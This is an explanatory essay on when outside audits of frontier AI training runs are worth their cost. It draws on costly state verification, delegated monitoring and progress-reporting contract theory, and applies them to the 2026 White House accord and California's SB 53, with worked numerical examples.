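# When an Outside Auditor of a Frontier AI Training Run Is Worth Its Cost: Costly State Verification and Delegated Monitoring

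## The choice between a developer's word and an outside check

In an outside audit of an AI training run, people who do not work for the developer check its reports about how it built a model and what the model can do. The companies that train the most advanced models know far more about them than investors and regulators do, and both groups rely heavily on the companies' own reports. An audit can narrow that gap, but it takes money, time and the attention of a small number of qualified experts, so it is not obvious when one is worthwhile. Economists have studied this kind of choice for decades, mostly between lenders and borrowers, under the names costly state verification and delegated monitoring.

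In the United States the choice became a practical one on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise of outside audits. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. It is Trump's preferred term, and on the same day he signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with it (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

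### The terms of the accord

The two-page accord commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces the main clauses. Each company must monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team must make sure that this monitoring works and that any faults it finds are fixed. The company must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from everyone involved, including the outside auditor.

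The audit clause is rather narrow. An auditor who follows it to the letter tests only whether a company's controls work as the company intended, not whether those controls are good or whether the company's public statements about a model are true. An auditor could find every monitor working as intended at a company whose published test scores are wrong. The clause also doesn't define "independent", and the company under audit hires the auditor.

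The September text had no dates. Trump's AI task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. By then the official list of participants named SpaceX instead of xAI, which was in the accord; both are Elon Musk's companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the timetable. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. They may also start a month before the company has standards for judging its controls.

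The December statement leaves the auditor's job slightly unclear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a version in which the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". If "to monitor model safety" applies to the auditor, the job is bigger than testing whether controls operate as intended. Stan's timetable applies the phrase only to the internal team.

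The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, a company that hires nobody by December 31 would break a promise but not a legal requirement.

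### What happens in a training run

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. In the first and usually longest stage, pretraining, computers show the model a stretch of text or other data, have it predict what comes next, measure its error (called the loss) and adjust all the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of words. In the later stages, called post-training, the developer's staff train the model on examples of good answers and reward it for success on tasks that a person or a program can grade. Much of a model's skill at long tasks comes from post-training, as does its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

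A frontier training run is one that produces one of the most capable models of its day. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, including those in the later stages of training. A good AI chip of the mid-2020s could plausibly sustain 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would take about 2.9 million days to reach the threshold, and 50,000 chips working together would take about 58 days.

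Over those weeks the developer's staff watch whether the loss falls. They save copies of the model, restart after crashes, and sometimes abandon an attempt and begin again. They know what went into the data and how much computing power the failures used. They also run tests well before outsiders hear of the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of three developers' safety policies, found that evaluations typically take place during training as well as before and after release. The staff also know how much effort they put into the tests. A model's score on a test of hacking skill, for example, depends on the tools it had, the instructions it received and the number of attempts it got, so a low score may reflect a weak model or a half-hearted test.

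An outsider with access to the finished model can measure some of its abilities independently, but it is much harder to learn from the model alone how the training run went or how the company operates. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function (2025)* lists things a company's own auditors might examine, including the validity of its evaluations, its post-training safeguards, and its access controls and logs. An outsider knows only what the company discloses about most of these.

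The developer discloses different things to different readers. The public gets a document describing a new model's tests and safeguards. SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to notify the state of serious incidents. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but this prohibition is of little use unless someone can find out that a statement is false. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the law's implementation, a year after its passage, as a set of choices that California is still making. Investors and lenders receive whatever information their contracts entitle them to, such as progress against milestones, computing power used, and revenue. All of these are self-reports, written by the party with the most to gain from a favourable account.

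### Trust, check or hire

In this section, the payer is the investor or regulator who relies on such a report and must decide whether a check is worth its cost. Under the accord, the developer hires the auditor, but outsiders still rely on the company's word. The payer has three options.

One option is to trust the report, which can be reasonable. If a developer says that its model writes good software, customers will find out within days of release whether it does, and a payer who can wait doesn't have to pay for an audit. Trust is also reasonable where the sums are small, or where a contract makes a false report expensive for the developer once the truth emerges. It is a poor choice where the truth may emerge only through the harm that the payer wanted to prevent.

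Another option is for the payer to check directly, using its own staff. This requires expertise and access, which governments are better placed than most to get. An executive order of June 2026 provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to a summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a page in a database of AI laws and policies. But the knowledge stays with whoever did the checking, and an investor learns nothing about a model from a test whose existence, terms and result are all secret. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), written to the president by AI policy advocates, objects to the confidentiality of the government's review process for frontier systems and urges the release of the framework behind it.

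The remaining option is to pay an auditor, an outside person or organisation with the skills that the payer lacks. The payer must then specify what to audit. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, distinguishes between audits of model behaviour, security, deployment, governance and training design. A clean result in one of these areas doesn't rule out problems in the others. Hiring an auditor also adds another party whose word the payer must take.

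Costly state verification is the theory of when to check a report. It starts from a contract in which one side knows how a venture turned out and the other can learn it only by paying. Some checking is needed to deter lies, but checking every report would waste money on honest people. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend asked which reports should trigger a check if the contract is to keep the informed side honest while spending as little as possible on checking. The "state" is the true state of affairs, which for a training run might be the model's real test score or the revenue it earned.

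Delegated monitoring concerns who should check when many people need the same information. If a hundred investors each send experts into the same company, they pay a hundred times for one answer. If each waits for the others, perhaps nobody checks. They could appoint a single agent to check for all of them, but the agent might be lazy or side with the company, so somebody has to check the agent too. Douglas Diamond asked in 1984 when delegation is still worthwhile after counting that extra cost, with a bank as the agent and its depositors as the people it acts for. The same worry surfaced soon after the White House accord. A commentary by Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, runs under the line "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai's firm sells AI assurance and so has an interest in the answer.

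### Which way the developer would lie

Both theories developed around lending, and their standard example is a borrower who hides success. The example applies to some AI cases but is misleading in others, because which lie benefits a developer depends on what the payer will do with the report.

A lender fears that the developer will understate its returns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender puts $100 million into a training run, and the developer must repay $100 million or everything the model earns, whichever is less. If the model earns $140 million, an honest developer repays $100 million and keeps $40 million. A developer that reports earnings of only $60 million, undetected, repays $60 million and keeps $80 million.

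An investor who funds a run in stages has the opposite problem. If the next $50 million is due when the model scores 80 per cent on an agreed test, and the model has reached 74, the developer gains by overstating progress. The investor can more or less believe a report of failure, since the developer loses money by making it.

A developer that misleads a regulator usually stands to gain time and freedom of action. If a dangerous capability would bring extra safeguards or a delayed release, the developer is tempted to understate it. The developer may also never declare the run. An audit of reports won't catch this, because there is no false report to find. The regulator would need other evidence, such as records of chip purchases and electricity use, or a tip from an employee.

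A developer can face these temptations at the same time. Investors may value a model's skill at finding software flaws while regulators see it as a hazard, so a company that reports to both has reason to overstate that skill to investors and understate it to regulators. A payer who could compare the two reports would have a cheap test of the company's honesty, though confidentiality terms may well prevent it.

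An audit designed for one payer may therefore be nearly useless to another. An auditor who suspects an inflated score will ask whether the test questions leaked into the training data and whether the company reported the best of many attempts. One who suspects a deflated score has to ask whether the staff gave the model too few attempts, withheld useful tools, or left a stronger version untested.

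### The cost of a check, and its errors

The verification cost of an audit is its total cost to everyone affected, of which the auditor's fee is only the visible part. An audit of one milestone report might, again with invented figures, involve a $1 million fee, $0.4 million of the developer's staff time, $1.5 million lost to delay, and a 1 per cent chance of a leak that would do $30 million of damage, which adds $0.3 million on average. The total is $3.2 million, and the fee is less than a third of it.

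Audits also make two kinds of mistakes. The detection rate is the probability that an audit exposes a materially false report, whether the developer lied or merely erred. The false alarm rate is the probability that an audit rejects a true report. Suppose the detection rate is 80 per cent, the false alarm rate is 5 per cent, and 20 out of 200 reports are false, though anyone paying for frontier runs would see far fewer than 200 reports.

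| | Audit rejects | Audit passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| True reports | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

Before the audit, one report in ten was false. Among those that pass, about one in 44 is. But 9 of the 25 rejections, or 36 per cent, fall on developers who told the truth. This share is much higher than the false alarm rate, which is the 5 per cent of true reports that the audit rejects, because most reports are true.

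At $3.2 million each, the 200 audits cost $640 million, or $40 million for every false report exposed, before counting any harm to the nine developers wrongly rejected. Because the payer knows that developers who lie do so to claim success, it can do better by auditing only those claims. If 100 of the reports truthfully describe a missed milestone, auditing the other 100 exposes the same 16 false reports for $320 million and reduces wrongful rejections from nine to four.

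## Deciding which reports to check

One rule is to audit only claims of success. The payer must choose a rule before any report arrives, and must assume that the developer knows it and will write its report accordingly. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out the best rule for a simple case with one investor and one firm.

### Why the best contract is a loan

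The two sides sign a contract before either knows how the venture will turn out. The contract lists which outcomes call for a check and the payment due for each outcome. Afterwards the firm sees the outcome, but the other side can learn it only through a check, which costs a known amount and always reveals the truth. The firm then announces whether there will be a check, much as a company declares bankruptcy. Townsend remarks that a firm might have to hire independent auditors to do the checking, but the model doesn't include any.

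Every report that goes unchecked must carry the same payment. Suppose a contract requires a developer to pay $40 million if its model earned $60 million and $50 million if it earned $80 million, and the investor checks neither report. A developer that earned $80 million will report $60 million and pay $10 million less. The investor will never collect the $50 million, and both sides can foresee this when they sign.

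A check is therefore useful only where the contract lets the developer pay less than this fixed amount. The developer must also want to ask for the check. In Townsend's model the firm bears the cost of the check, so the reduced payment plus that cost must be less than the fixed payment. Otherwise the firm would pay the fixed amount and not ask for a check.

This relief should go to the low outcomes. Townsend's firm dislikes risk, so it values a dollar of relief most when it has earned least, and he proved, under some further assumptions, that the best contract requires checking every outcome below a cutoff and none above it. More basically, a developer with $10 million cannot pay $40 million. The result is a familiar contract in which the firm owes a fixed sum, pays it if it can, and otherwise has its books checked.

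*Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts* (Gale and Hellwig, 1985) also found that a standard debt contract is best in a simple model of borrowing and lending. The result doesn't require risk aversion. *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt* (Villamil, 2005) explains that when both parties care only about average payoffs, debt is best because it requires the least spending on checks. Because the investor takes everything when the firm defaults, the investor can accept a smaller fixed payment in good times. The firm then falls short of that payment in fewer cases, so fewer checks are needed.

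### The loan in numbers

Suppose a training run will earn between $0 and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. The investor puts in $30 million and wants $30 million back on average. A check costs the investor $5 million. These figures, and those in the examples that follow, are invented.

The investor breaks even with a debt of 40. If the run always earned at least 40, the investor would collect 40. In four cases out of ten it earns less, by 20 on average, which reduces the investor's average return by 8. Each of those cases also requires a check costing 5, which reduces the average return by another 2. That leaves 40 − 8 − 2 = 30.

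If the investor takes a percentage of the earnings instead, the payment depends on the outcome at every level of earnings. Every report therefore needs a check, and checks cost 5 on average. The investor has to take 70 per cent to break even. The developer keeps 15 on average, compared with 18 under the loan, because the loan saves 3 on checks. Townsend draws the same contrast between shares and bonds. Outside shareholders have to verify the firm's claimed profits, while bondholders need to do so only in a bankruptcy.

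The table adds two variations. In one, a more lenient investor takes only half of what it finds in a default. If it finds enough to cover the full payment, the developer still owes the full payment, so a successful developer can't get the discount by asking for a check. In the other, the contract is an ordinary loan but a check costs 15.

| Contract | Fixed payment | Outcomes checked | Average cost of checks | Developer keeps on average |
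|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 40 | 40% | 2 | 18 |
| Loan, investor takes half in default | 60 | 60% | 3 | 17 |
| 70 per cent of earnings | none | 100% | 5 | 15 |
| Loan, each check costs 15 | 50 | 50% | 7.5 | 12.5 |

Leniency leaves the developer worse off on average, because the developer has to promise 60 in good times to make up for it. In the last row, checks cost more and the investor checks more often, because the fixed payment must rise to recover their cost and more outcomes then fall short of it. If a check costs more than about 22.5, no loan returns the 30, although the run would earn 50 on average. Gale and Hellwig proved more generally that where costly bankruptcy is possible, investment is strictly lower than it would be if both sides could see the outcome.

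### Checking at random

A lender under this contract checks every borrower who defaults. Townsend himself pointed out that this is more checking than is needed to keep borrowers honest. A developer will tell the truth if lying is risky enough, even if it isn't certain to be caught.

Suppose a run earns either 20 or 100 with equal odds, the investment is still 30, and a check still costs 5. If the investor checks every report of 20, the developer must pay 45 when the run succeeds. If the investor checks only about 27 per cent of these reports, and a developer caught hiding 100 loses everything, the payment after a success can fall to about 41.3. A developer that earned 100 then keeps about 58.7 by telling the truth. If it reports 20 instead, it keeps 80 when the investor doesn't check and nothing when the investor does, which also averages about 58.7, so it gains nothing by lying. The average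 cost of checks falls from 2.5 to about 0.7.

*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) characterises the best schemes of this type for a payer who doesn't know how much wealth the other side has. An efficient scheme makes an audit less likely as reported wealth rises. It also gives rebates after an audit, which *A Theory of Auditing and Plunder* (Border and Sobel, 1985), an earlier version about taxpayers and the IRS, describes as rebates for telling the truth. Liars never collect the rebate, so the payer can make lying less attractive by charging more for low reports that escape an audit, and return the money to honest people when it audits them. The payer could do something similar with an AI developer by reimbursing it for the staff time and delay caused by an audit if its report turns out to be true.

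Random checks pose a problem for the theory of debt, because a lender who uses them no longer has an ordinary debt contract. Townsend conceded that they limit the force of his main result. Villamil (2005), in *Financial Contracts and Enforcement*, calls the objection well known and attributes it to Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png. Random checks are fairly common outside lending, and Townsend gives the examples of government audits of banks, companies' monitoring of their own divisions, and tax audits.

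The same reasoning applies in reverse when the liar wants to claim more instead of less. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a payer who commits to an audit probability for each possible claim when everyone would like to overstate. In their formulas, the audit probability rises with the amount a claim pays relative to the penalty for lying. Suppose three milestones release $10 million, $20 million and $40 million, and a developer caught in a lie pays back $50 million. A developer that has reached only the lowest milestone can have $10 million honestly. To make the bigger claims worth no more than that, the payer must audit 20 per cent of claims to the middle milestone and 60 per cent of claims to the top one, but needn't audit claims to the lowest.

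### How large the penalty must be

In the two-outcome loan, a 27 per cent chance of a check was enough because the developer had so much to lose. A general condition needs four quantities. Let g be the gain from a lie that nobody discovers, F the loss, compared with telling the truth, if an audit exposes it, p the probability of a check, and q the detection rate. A lie comes to light with probability pq. It brings g the rest of the time, so lying does not pay if

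pq × F ≥ (1 − pq) × g, or equivalently pq ≥ g/(g + F).

In the loan, g was 21.3, F was 58.7 and q was 100 per cent, which gives the 27 per cent.

The payer can choose p, but p can't exceed 100 per cent, so pq can't exceed q. If q is lower than g/(g + F), a developer profits from lying even when the payer checks every report. The payer then needs better audits or larger penalties. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, the penalty must be at least a quarter of the gain.

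A payer who can impose very large penalties can check hardly any reports. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) places a "Verify-All" mechanism at one end of the range and a "Huge-Penalty" mechanism at the other. Townsend noticed that if punishment had no limit, checks could be made as rare as one liked, but not eliminated. In *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe*, Polinsky shows that the fine for hiding wealth to escape a fine should equal the original fine divided by the probability of an audit. An offender who escapes a $1 million fine by lying, with a one in five chance of an audit, should therefore owe $5 million if caught. This is the same condition as above with perfect detection, since g + F is then the total that a caught liar pays.

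The condition also assumes that exposure wipes out the gain. If the developer pays the penalty but keeps what the lie earned, the payer needs pq ≥ g/F, which is harder to meet and is impossible if the penalty is smaller than the gain. Das and colleagues assume that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, and give two real examples of how a government might set it. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, and Virginia charges a driver who evades a toll the toll itself plus a fee of up to $100. A flat fee works for tolls because tolls are small, but a penalty of five times the gain deters at a 20 per cent chance of exposure, however large the sums are.

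The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), part of SB 53, caps the civil penalty for a large frontier developer at $1 million per violation. The cap covers false statements, missed disclosures and failures to follow the company's own safety framework. Suppose a developer gains $500 million from a false statement about risk that gets its model to market sooner. The table shows how often the state would have to check such statements to deter the lie, if an audit detects 80 per cent of lies and a developer that is caught loses the whole gain.

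| Loss if caught, F | Chance of exposure needed, pq | Share of statements to check |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 99.8% | impossible |
| $10 million | 98.0% | impossible |
| $100 million | 83.3% | impossible |
| $125 million | 80.0% | 100% |
| $300 million | 62.5% | 78% |
| $2 billion | 20.0% | 25% |

One maximum penalty is far smaller than the penalty required. In practice the shortfall is worse, because a civil penalty doesn't take away the profits. A developer that was certain to be caught would still gain $499 million. The state could charge several violations at once, but it would need 125 of them even on the generous assumption in the table. The cap is also small compared with the harm the law addresses. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk partly by property damage of more than $1 billion, a thousand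 times the cap.

A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists changes to SB 53, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and an exemption for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Based on the table, even the higher maximum wouldn't have deterred a lie worth $500 million. The exemption is fair to honest developers, but it means that an auditor can't prove a violation just by proving that a statement was false.

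SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would have required annual outside audits and set penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that used $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would match the $100 million and $300 million rows. The first would be slightly too small, and the second would be enough if the state checked about four statements in five. An early version of SB 53 also required audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law requires no outside audit.

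A developer stands to lose more than the fine. The law firm Steptoe's note *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* mentions lost goodwill among AI users alongside penalties sought by the state's attorney general. If exposure would cost the developer $500 million in lost customers and funding on top of the gain, the state would need to check about 63 per cent of statements. But customers and investors can react only to what they hear about. The White House accord provides only for audits that are reported to a committee of the company's board, which put little of that custom and funding at risk.

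### Keeping the promise to check

Suppose the penalties are large enough and the payer has announced the right frequency of checks. If the announcement works, every report is true, and the payer is about to spend money on checks that will find nothing.

In the first loan, a developer that earned 10 reports this and offers the investor 10. The investor correctly believes the report, so it would rather take the 10 than spend 5 on a check. But a developer that earned 100 can predict this, and it will offer 10 too. Developers were honest only because the investor was willing to check, but checking is pointless if they are honest. Economists say that the payer lacks commitment if it can't bind itself in advance to carry out such checks.

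A payer that could commit in advance to checking often enough would face no lies, but without that commitment some lying persists. Suppose an audit costs $3.2 million and detects 80 per cent of false milestone claims, and exposing one saves the payer $50 million. Ignoring false alarms, the audit pays for itself only if at least 8 per cent of claims are false, because 0.08 × 0.8 × 50 = 3.2. If fewer are false, the payer stops checking and lying becomes profitable, while if more are false, the payer checks every claim and lying becomes unprofitable, provided penalties are adequate. The share of false claims therefore settles at about 8 per cent, with the payer checking just often enough to leave developers indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

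*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies a payer that cannot commit to auditing in advance, so the contract must give it a reason to audit as well as give the other side a reason to comply. The payer audits more often than it would with commitment, and some cheating remains. In *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026), by contrast, a payer with no private information checks more when it can commit, because a visible promise to check induces more care in the people it oversees. Khalil's payer can also redesign the rest of the contract, while the payer in *Audit the Auditors* chooses only how hard to check. Both models imply worse conduct without commitment.

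Gao and colleagues also compare expertise with commitment to a fixed schedule. Their example is American accounting, where practising auditors used to review each other's work and a public board took over inspecting listed companies' audits after 2002. A reviewer with good private information can decide afterwards which cases look wrong, while a public inspector follows a schedule fixed in advance. Judgment is better if the private information is good enough, but the schedule becomes relatively better as checks become more expensive. A regulator with an informant inside an AI company might therefore do well to keep its discretion, but one that sees only what the company publishes would do better with a schedule.

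In *Optimal Contracts when Enforcement is a Decision Variable* (Krasa and Villamil, 2000), simple debt is best when commitment is limited, and random schemes are best when the parties can commit fully. In the model, the borrower chooses a voluntary payment, the parties can renegotiate, and the lender then decides whether to go to court. Villamil explains that a borrower that pays in full reveals only that it could afford to, so there is no new information to prompt renegotiation. A borrower in default pays nothing voluntarily, and the lender goes to court because there is money to collect. In the first loan, defaulting developers have 20 on average and a check costs 5, so an investor who has received nothing gains about 15 by enforcing and would do so without having promised to.

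Enforcement isn't always so reliable. In a related model, Hvide and Leite's *Optimal Debt Contracts Under Costly Enforcement*, debt is still the best contract, but lenders are sometimes lenient and some borrowers default even though they could pay. A safety regulator has a bigger difficulty, because an audit usually brings it no money. Ahmadzadeh (2024), in *Costly state verification with Limited Commitment*, studies a case closer to a regulator's, with orders and inspections but no payments. A regulator that can commit to both its orders and its inspections does best by inspecting some of those it oversees at random and rewarding them for having told the truth. If it can commit to only one of the two, its preferred outcome has no random inspections.

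One way for the payer to commit to checking is to hand the decision to someone with different incentives. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) considers a government that can make binding promises only about the totals of its tax audits, because outsiders can't see the details. The government does as well as one with full commitment if it delegates audit policy to a manager whose pay depends on those totals, but not if it promises the same totals and runs the audits itself. Another way is to keep the report from the payer. In *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017), the party in the developer's position reports to a mediator, who picks a contract at random. The payer sees the contract but not the report, so it doesn't learn enough to decide that checking isn't worthwhile.

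Simpler devices may be enough. Townsend imagined choosing which reports to check by drawing from an urn that both sides know about. A public lottery for audits would work the same way, provided that the payer can't cancel an audit after the draw. Paying the auditor in advance also helps. If $1 million of the $3.2 million cost is a fee that has already been paid, an audit is worth completing once 5.5 per cent of claims are false, compared with 8 per cent before. The White House accord is weak on this point because it gives the auditors no deadline for finishing any work.

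Some evidence suggests that promising audits changes conduct. *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (Ablyatifov and Lukyanov, 2026) cites a study by Benjamin Olken in which an announced increase in the probability of audits reduced missing spending on village roads, measured against engineers' independent estimates. In the paper's own model, a funder that can't promise future audits audits only some grants once it trusts an agency enough. The agency knows in advance which grants those are, so a dishonest one can pass each audit and steal from the other grants. A clean result covers only the project inspected. A payer who exempts some of an AI developer's reports from checks because of its good record would run the same risk if the developer could tell which reports were exempt.

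### When "safe to proceed" is the normal report

A lender saves so much on checks because most borrowers pay, and it investigates only those who don't. For a regulator of frontier AI, the suspicious report is the common one. A dishonest developer would report "safe to proceed", but honest developers nearly always report this too, since they fix a model or add safeguards before asking to release it.

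Suppose that 95 out of 100 reports say that a model is safe to proceed. The regulator need not check the other five, because a developer has little reason to invent a danger. At $3.2 million each, checking the 95 costs $304 million and checking all 100 costs $320 million, so almost all of the saving in the lending model is lost. Random checks can restore it. With a penalty four times the gain and a detection rate of 80 per cent, checking a quarter of the 95 reports is enough to deter lies, at about $76 million. Penalties and commitment therefore matter more to an AI regulator than to a lender, who can save on checks by reading the reports.

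Investors fall in between. An investor with a fixed claim on a developer's revenue is in the position Townsend describes. An investor who pays by milestone has reason to suspect reports of success, which are also the normal reports if developers reach most of their milestones.

The rule that all unchecked reports must carry the same payment has a counterpart in regulation. If a report of "low risk" brings lighter safeguards than a report of "moderate risk", and nobody checks either, every developer will report low risk. The regulator can respond by treating all unchecked models alike. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, analyse a rule of this sort for an informed party who always wants to go further than the payer would like. The informed party may do anything up to a threshold without a check. To go further, it must ask for verification, and it then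 gets whatever the evidence justifies. They find that this rule is best if verification is cheap enough.

For AI, such a rule might let a developer release any model under a standard set of strict safeguards and require an audit only if the developer wants to drop some of them. The normal report would then need no check, as in lending. But the regulator would have to choose safeguards that are adequate for a model it hasn't examined, and be able to see whether the developer was using them. Halac and Yared also find that the simple threshold can fail when verification is expensive, and the payer may then do better to verify only intermediate requests.

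The regulator can't rely on the risk of accidents to make a company take care. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, model a company that can save money by skipping safety measures but loses its payment if harm follows. If harm is rare enough, no contract that only pays the company a share of the value it creates will make it take care. Suppose the safety measures cost $20 million and the payment is $200 million. A company that skips them comes out ahead unless its chance of losing the payment is at least 10 per cent. If the chance of an accident is 1 per cent, the payer must also inspect at random with a probability of about 9 per cent. This low rate is enough because a company that fails an inspection loses the whole payment. A regulator with the power to stop a release could impose that kind of penalty, but California's $1 million penalty is a tiny fraction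 of it.

All these models assume that the company knows the truth about itself. Townsend's firm sees its own earnings exactly, but an AI developer may wrongly believe that its model is safe, and a penalty can't deter a mistake that the developer doesn't know it is making. Suppose that 3 of the 95 "safe to proceed" reports are honest errors, and that an audit detects errors as often as lies. Auditing a quarter of the reports finds 0.6 of these errors on average, and auditing all 95 finds 2.4. The extra audits cost $228 million, or about $127 million for each additional error found. If a dangerous release would do more harm than that, the regulator should check every report, even though far fewer checks would keep developers honest.

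## Getting honest progress reports without an auditor

The rules for choosing which reports to check assume that the payer can check something. An investor in a training run often can't, because only the developer's staff can tell whether a new method works. But the investor controls the money and the timetable, and may be able to use them to get honest reports. An auditor is then worth no more than the difference between what the investor earns with self-reports and what it would earn if it could see everything.

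Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, work out the best contract for a payer in this position. They leave costly audits to later research, but their formulas are enough to calculate the difference.

### A breakthrough that only the developer sees

In their model, a project needs two breakthroughs, one after the other. For an AI developer, the first might be a training method that works at small scale, and the second a finished model that customers will pay for. Everyone can see the second breakthrough, but only the developer sees the first, and it can't prove that the first has happened. The payer covers the running costs and can stop paying at any time, which ends the project for good.

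Breakthroughs arrive at random, at a steady average rate, as long as the developer works. But the developer can secretly divert the money, for instance by using the computing power for research its staff prefer, and then no breakthrough comes. The developer has no funds of its own, so the payer can't fine it, only withhold a reward. This makes lying harder to deter, because a developer with no prospect of a reward has nothing to lose by it.

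False progress reporting is common in this kind of work. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86 per cent of software practitioners had come across it, mostly in estimates and status reports.

The figures in this example are invented, and the unit is $100 million. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at an average rate of one a year, the finished model is worth 10 to the payer, the project costs 1 a year to run, and a year of diverted money is worth 0.5 to the developer. With an honest developer, the two breakthroughs would take two years on average, so the project would be worth 10 − 2 = 8, and the payer should never give up on it.

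The payer must set a time limit because the developer could divert the money. If the payer funds the project for up to four years, the developer can gain 2 by diverting money the whole time. To get honest work, the payer must therefore promise rewards worth at least 2 on average. A longer limit makes success more likely but also raises the developer's share.

### Why one deadline isn't enough

The simplest contract has one deadline and pays only for a finished model. A developer that still lacks the first breakthrough a month before the deadline has about a 0.33 per cent chance of making both breakthroughs in time, while diverting the last month's money is worth about 0.04. To make work more attractive than diverting the money, the payer would have to pay about 12.7 for success, which is more than the model is worth. The developer therefore gives up and diverts the rest of the money. Green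 and Taylor prove that this happens towards the end of any such contract, unless the reward is unlimited.

A payer who could see the first breakthrough would set an earlier deadline for it and stop the project if the developer missed that deadline. This fails if the payer relies on self-reports, because a developer about to miss the earlier deadline would claim success and then divert money until the final one. The payer could get honest reports by offering severance pay equal to what the developer would gain by lying. This is better than having only the final deadline, but it ends projects that might still have succeeded.

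### The soft deadline and probation

In the best contract, the earlier deadline is soft. With the figures above, the payer funds the project for 2.95 years without asking for reports, and about 79 per cent of projects finish in that time. The payment for finishing falls from about 3.1 at the start to about 1.7 at the soft deadline, so the developer earns more by finishing sooner.

If the project is unfinished after 2.95 years, the payer asks whether the first breakthrough has happened. If the developer says yes, it gets up to 1.32 more years of funding to finish. If it says no, it goes on probation, during which the payer keeps funding the project but may end it at random, with a chance of about 6 per cent each month. If the developer reports the breakthrough during probation, it gets the same 1.32 years from that date.

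The final deadline is short so that a false claim isn't worth making. A developer that falsely claims a breakthrough can divert money for 1.32 years, which is worth 0.66 to it. If it admits the truth and works, it has a 57 per cent chance of making the breakthrough before the payer ends the project. A breakthrough at that point is worth 1.16 to the developer, so honesty is also worth 0.66. Green and Taylor call this the no-false-progress condition. If the final deadline were two years, a false claim would be worth 1, and every developer without a breakthrough would claim to have one.

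A developer that has made the breakthrough strictly prefers to report it. It has a 73 per cent chance of finishing within the 1.32-year deadline, while on probation it would risk losing the project with no benefit in return. The deadline is attractive to a developer with one step left but nearly useless to an honest one with two, so the payer can tell them apart without any evidence.

Green and Taylor know of no funder that openly uses random cancellation. They point out that the payer can secretly draw a cancellation date in advance instead of randomizing every month. They also see something similar in vague grant rules. The US National Science Foundation, for example, "reserves the right" to withhold later payments from researchers who don't report, without saying when.

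### How much a perfect auditor could add

The payer's expected return under this contract takes two steps to calculate. The first gives the length of the final deadline, x, from the condition

(x + 2)e^(−x) = (10 − 2)/(10 − 1) ≈ 0.889,

so x ≈ 1.32 years. If the soft deadline is at t years, the payer's return is

8 × [1 − (t + 2)/(x + 2) × e^(−t)] − 0.5 × (t + x).

The first term is what the project produces after running costs, and the second is the developer's share. The return is highest at t ≈ 2.95, where it is 7.37 − 2.13 = 5.24.

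Suppose a perfect and free auditor tells the payer as soon as the first breakthrough happens. Then the no-false-progress condition no longer applies. With w years left for the final stage, the payer's return from that stage is 9 × (1 − e^(−w)) − 0.5w, which is Green and Taylor's formula for a project with only one stage.

Before the breakthrough, let s be the number of years left to make it. The developer will work only if a breakthrough improves its prospects by 0.5, the value of a year's diversion. The payer can arrange this by giving it s + 1 years to finish. Over any short period the payer bears the running cost, may move to the final stage, and loses some of the time left, so its return P(s) satisfies

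P(s) + P′(s) = 9 × (1 − e^(−(s+1))) − 0.5 × (s + 1) − 1.

The return is zero when no time is left, so the solution is

P(s) = 8 × (1 − e^(−s)) − 3.31 × s × e^(−s) − 0.5s.

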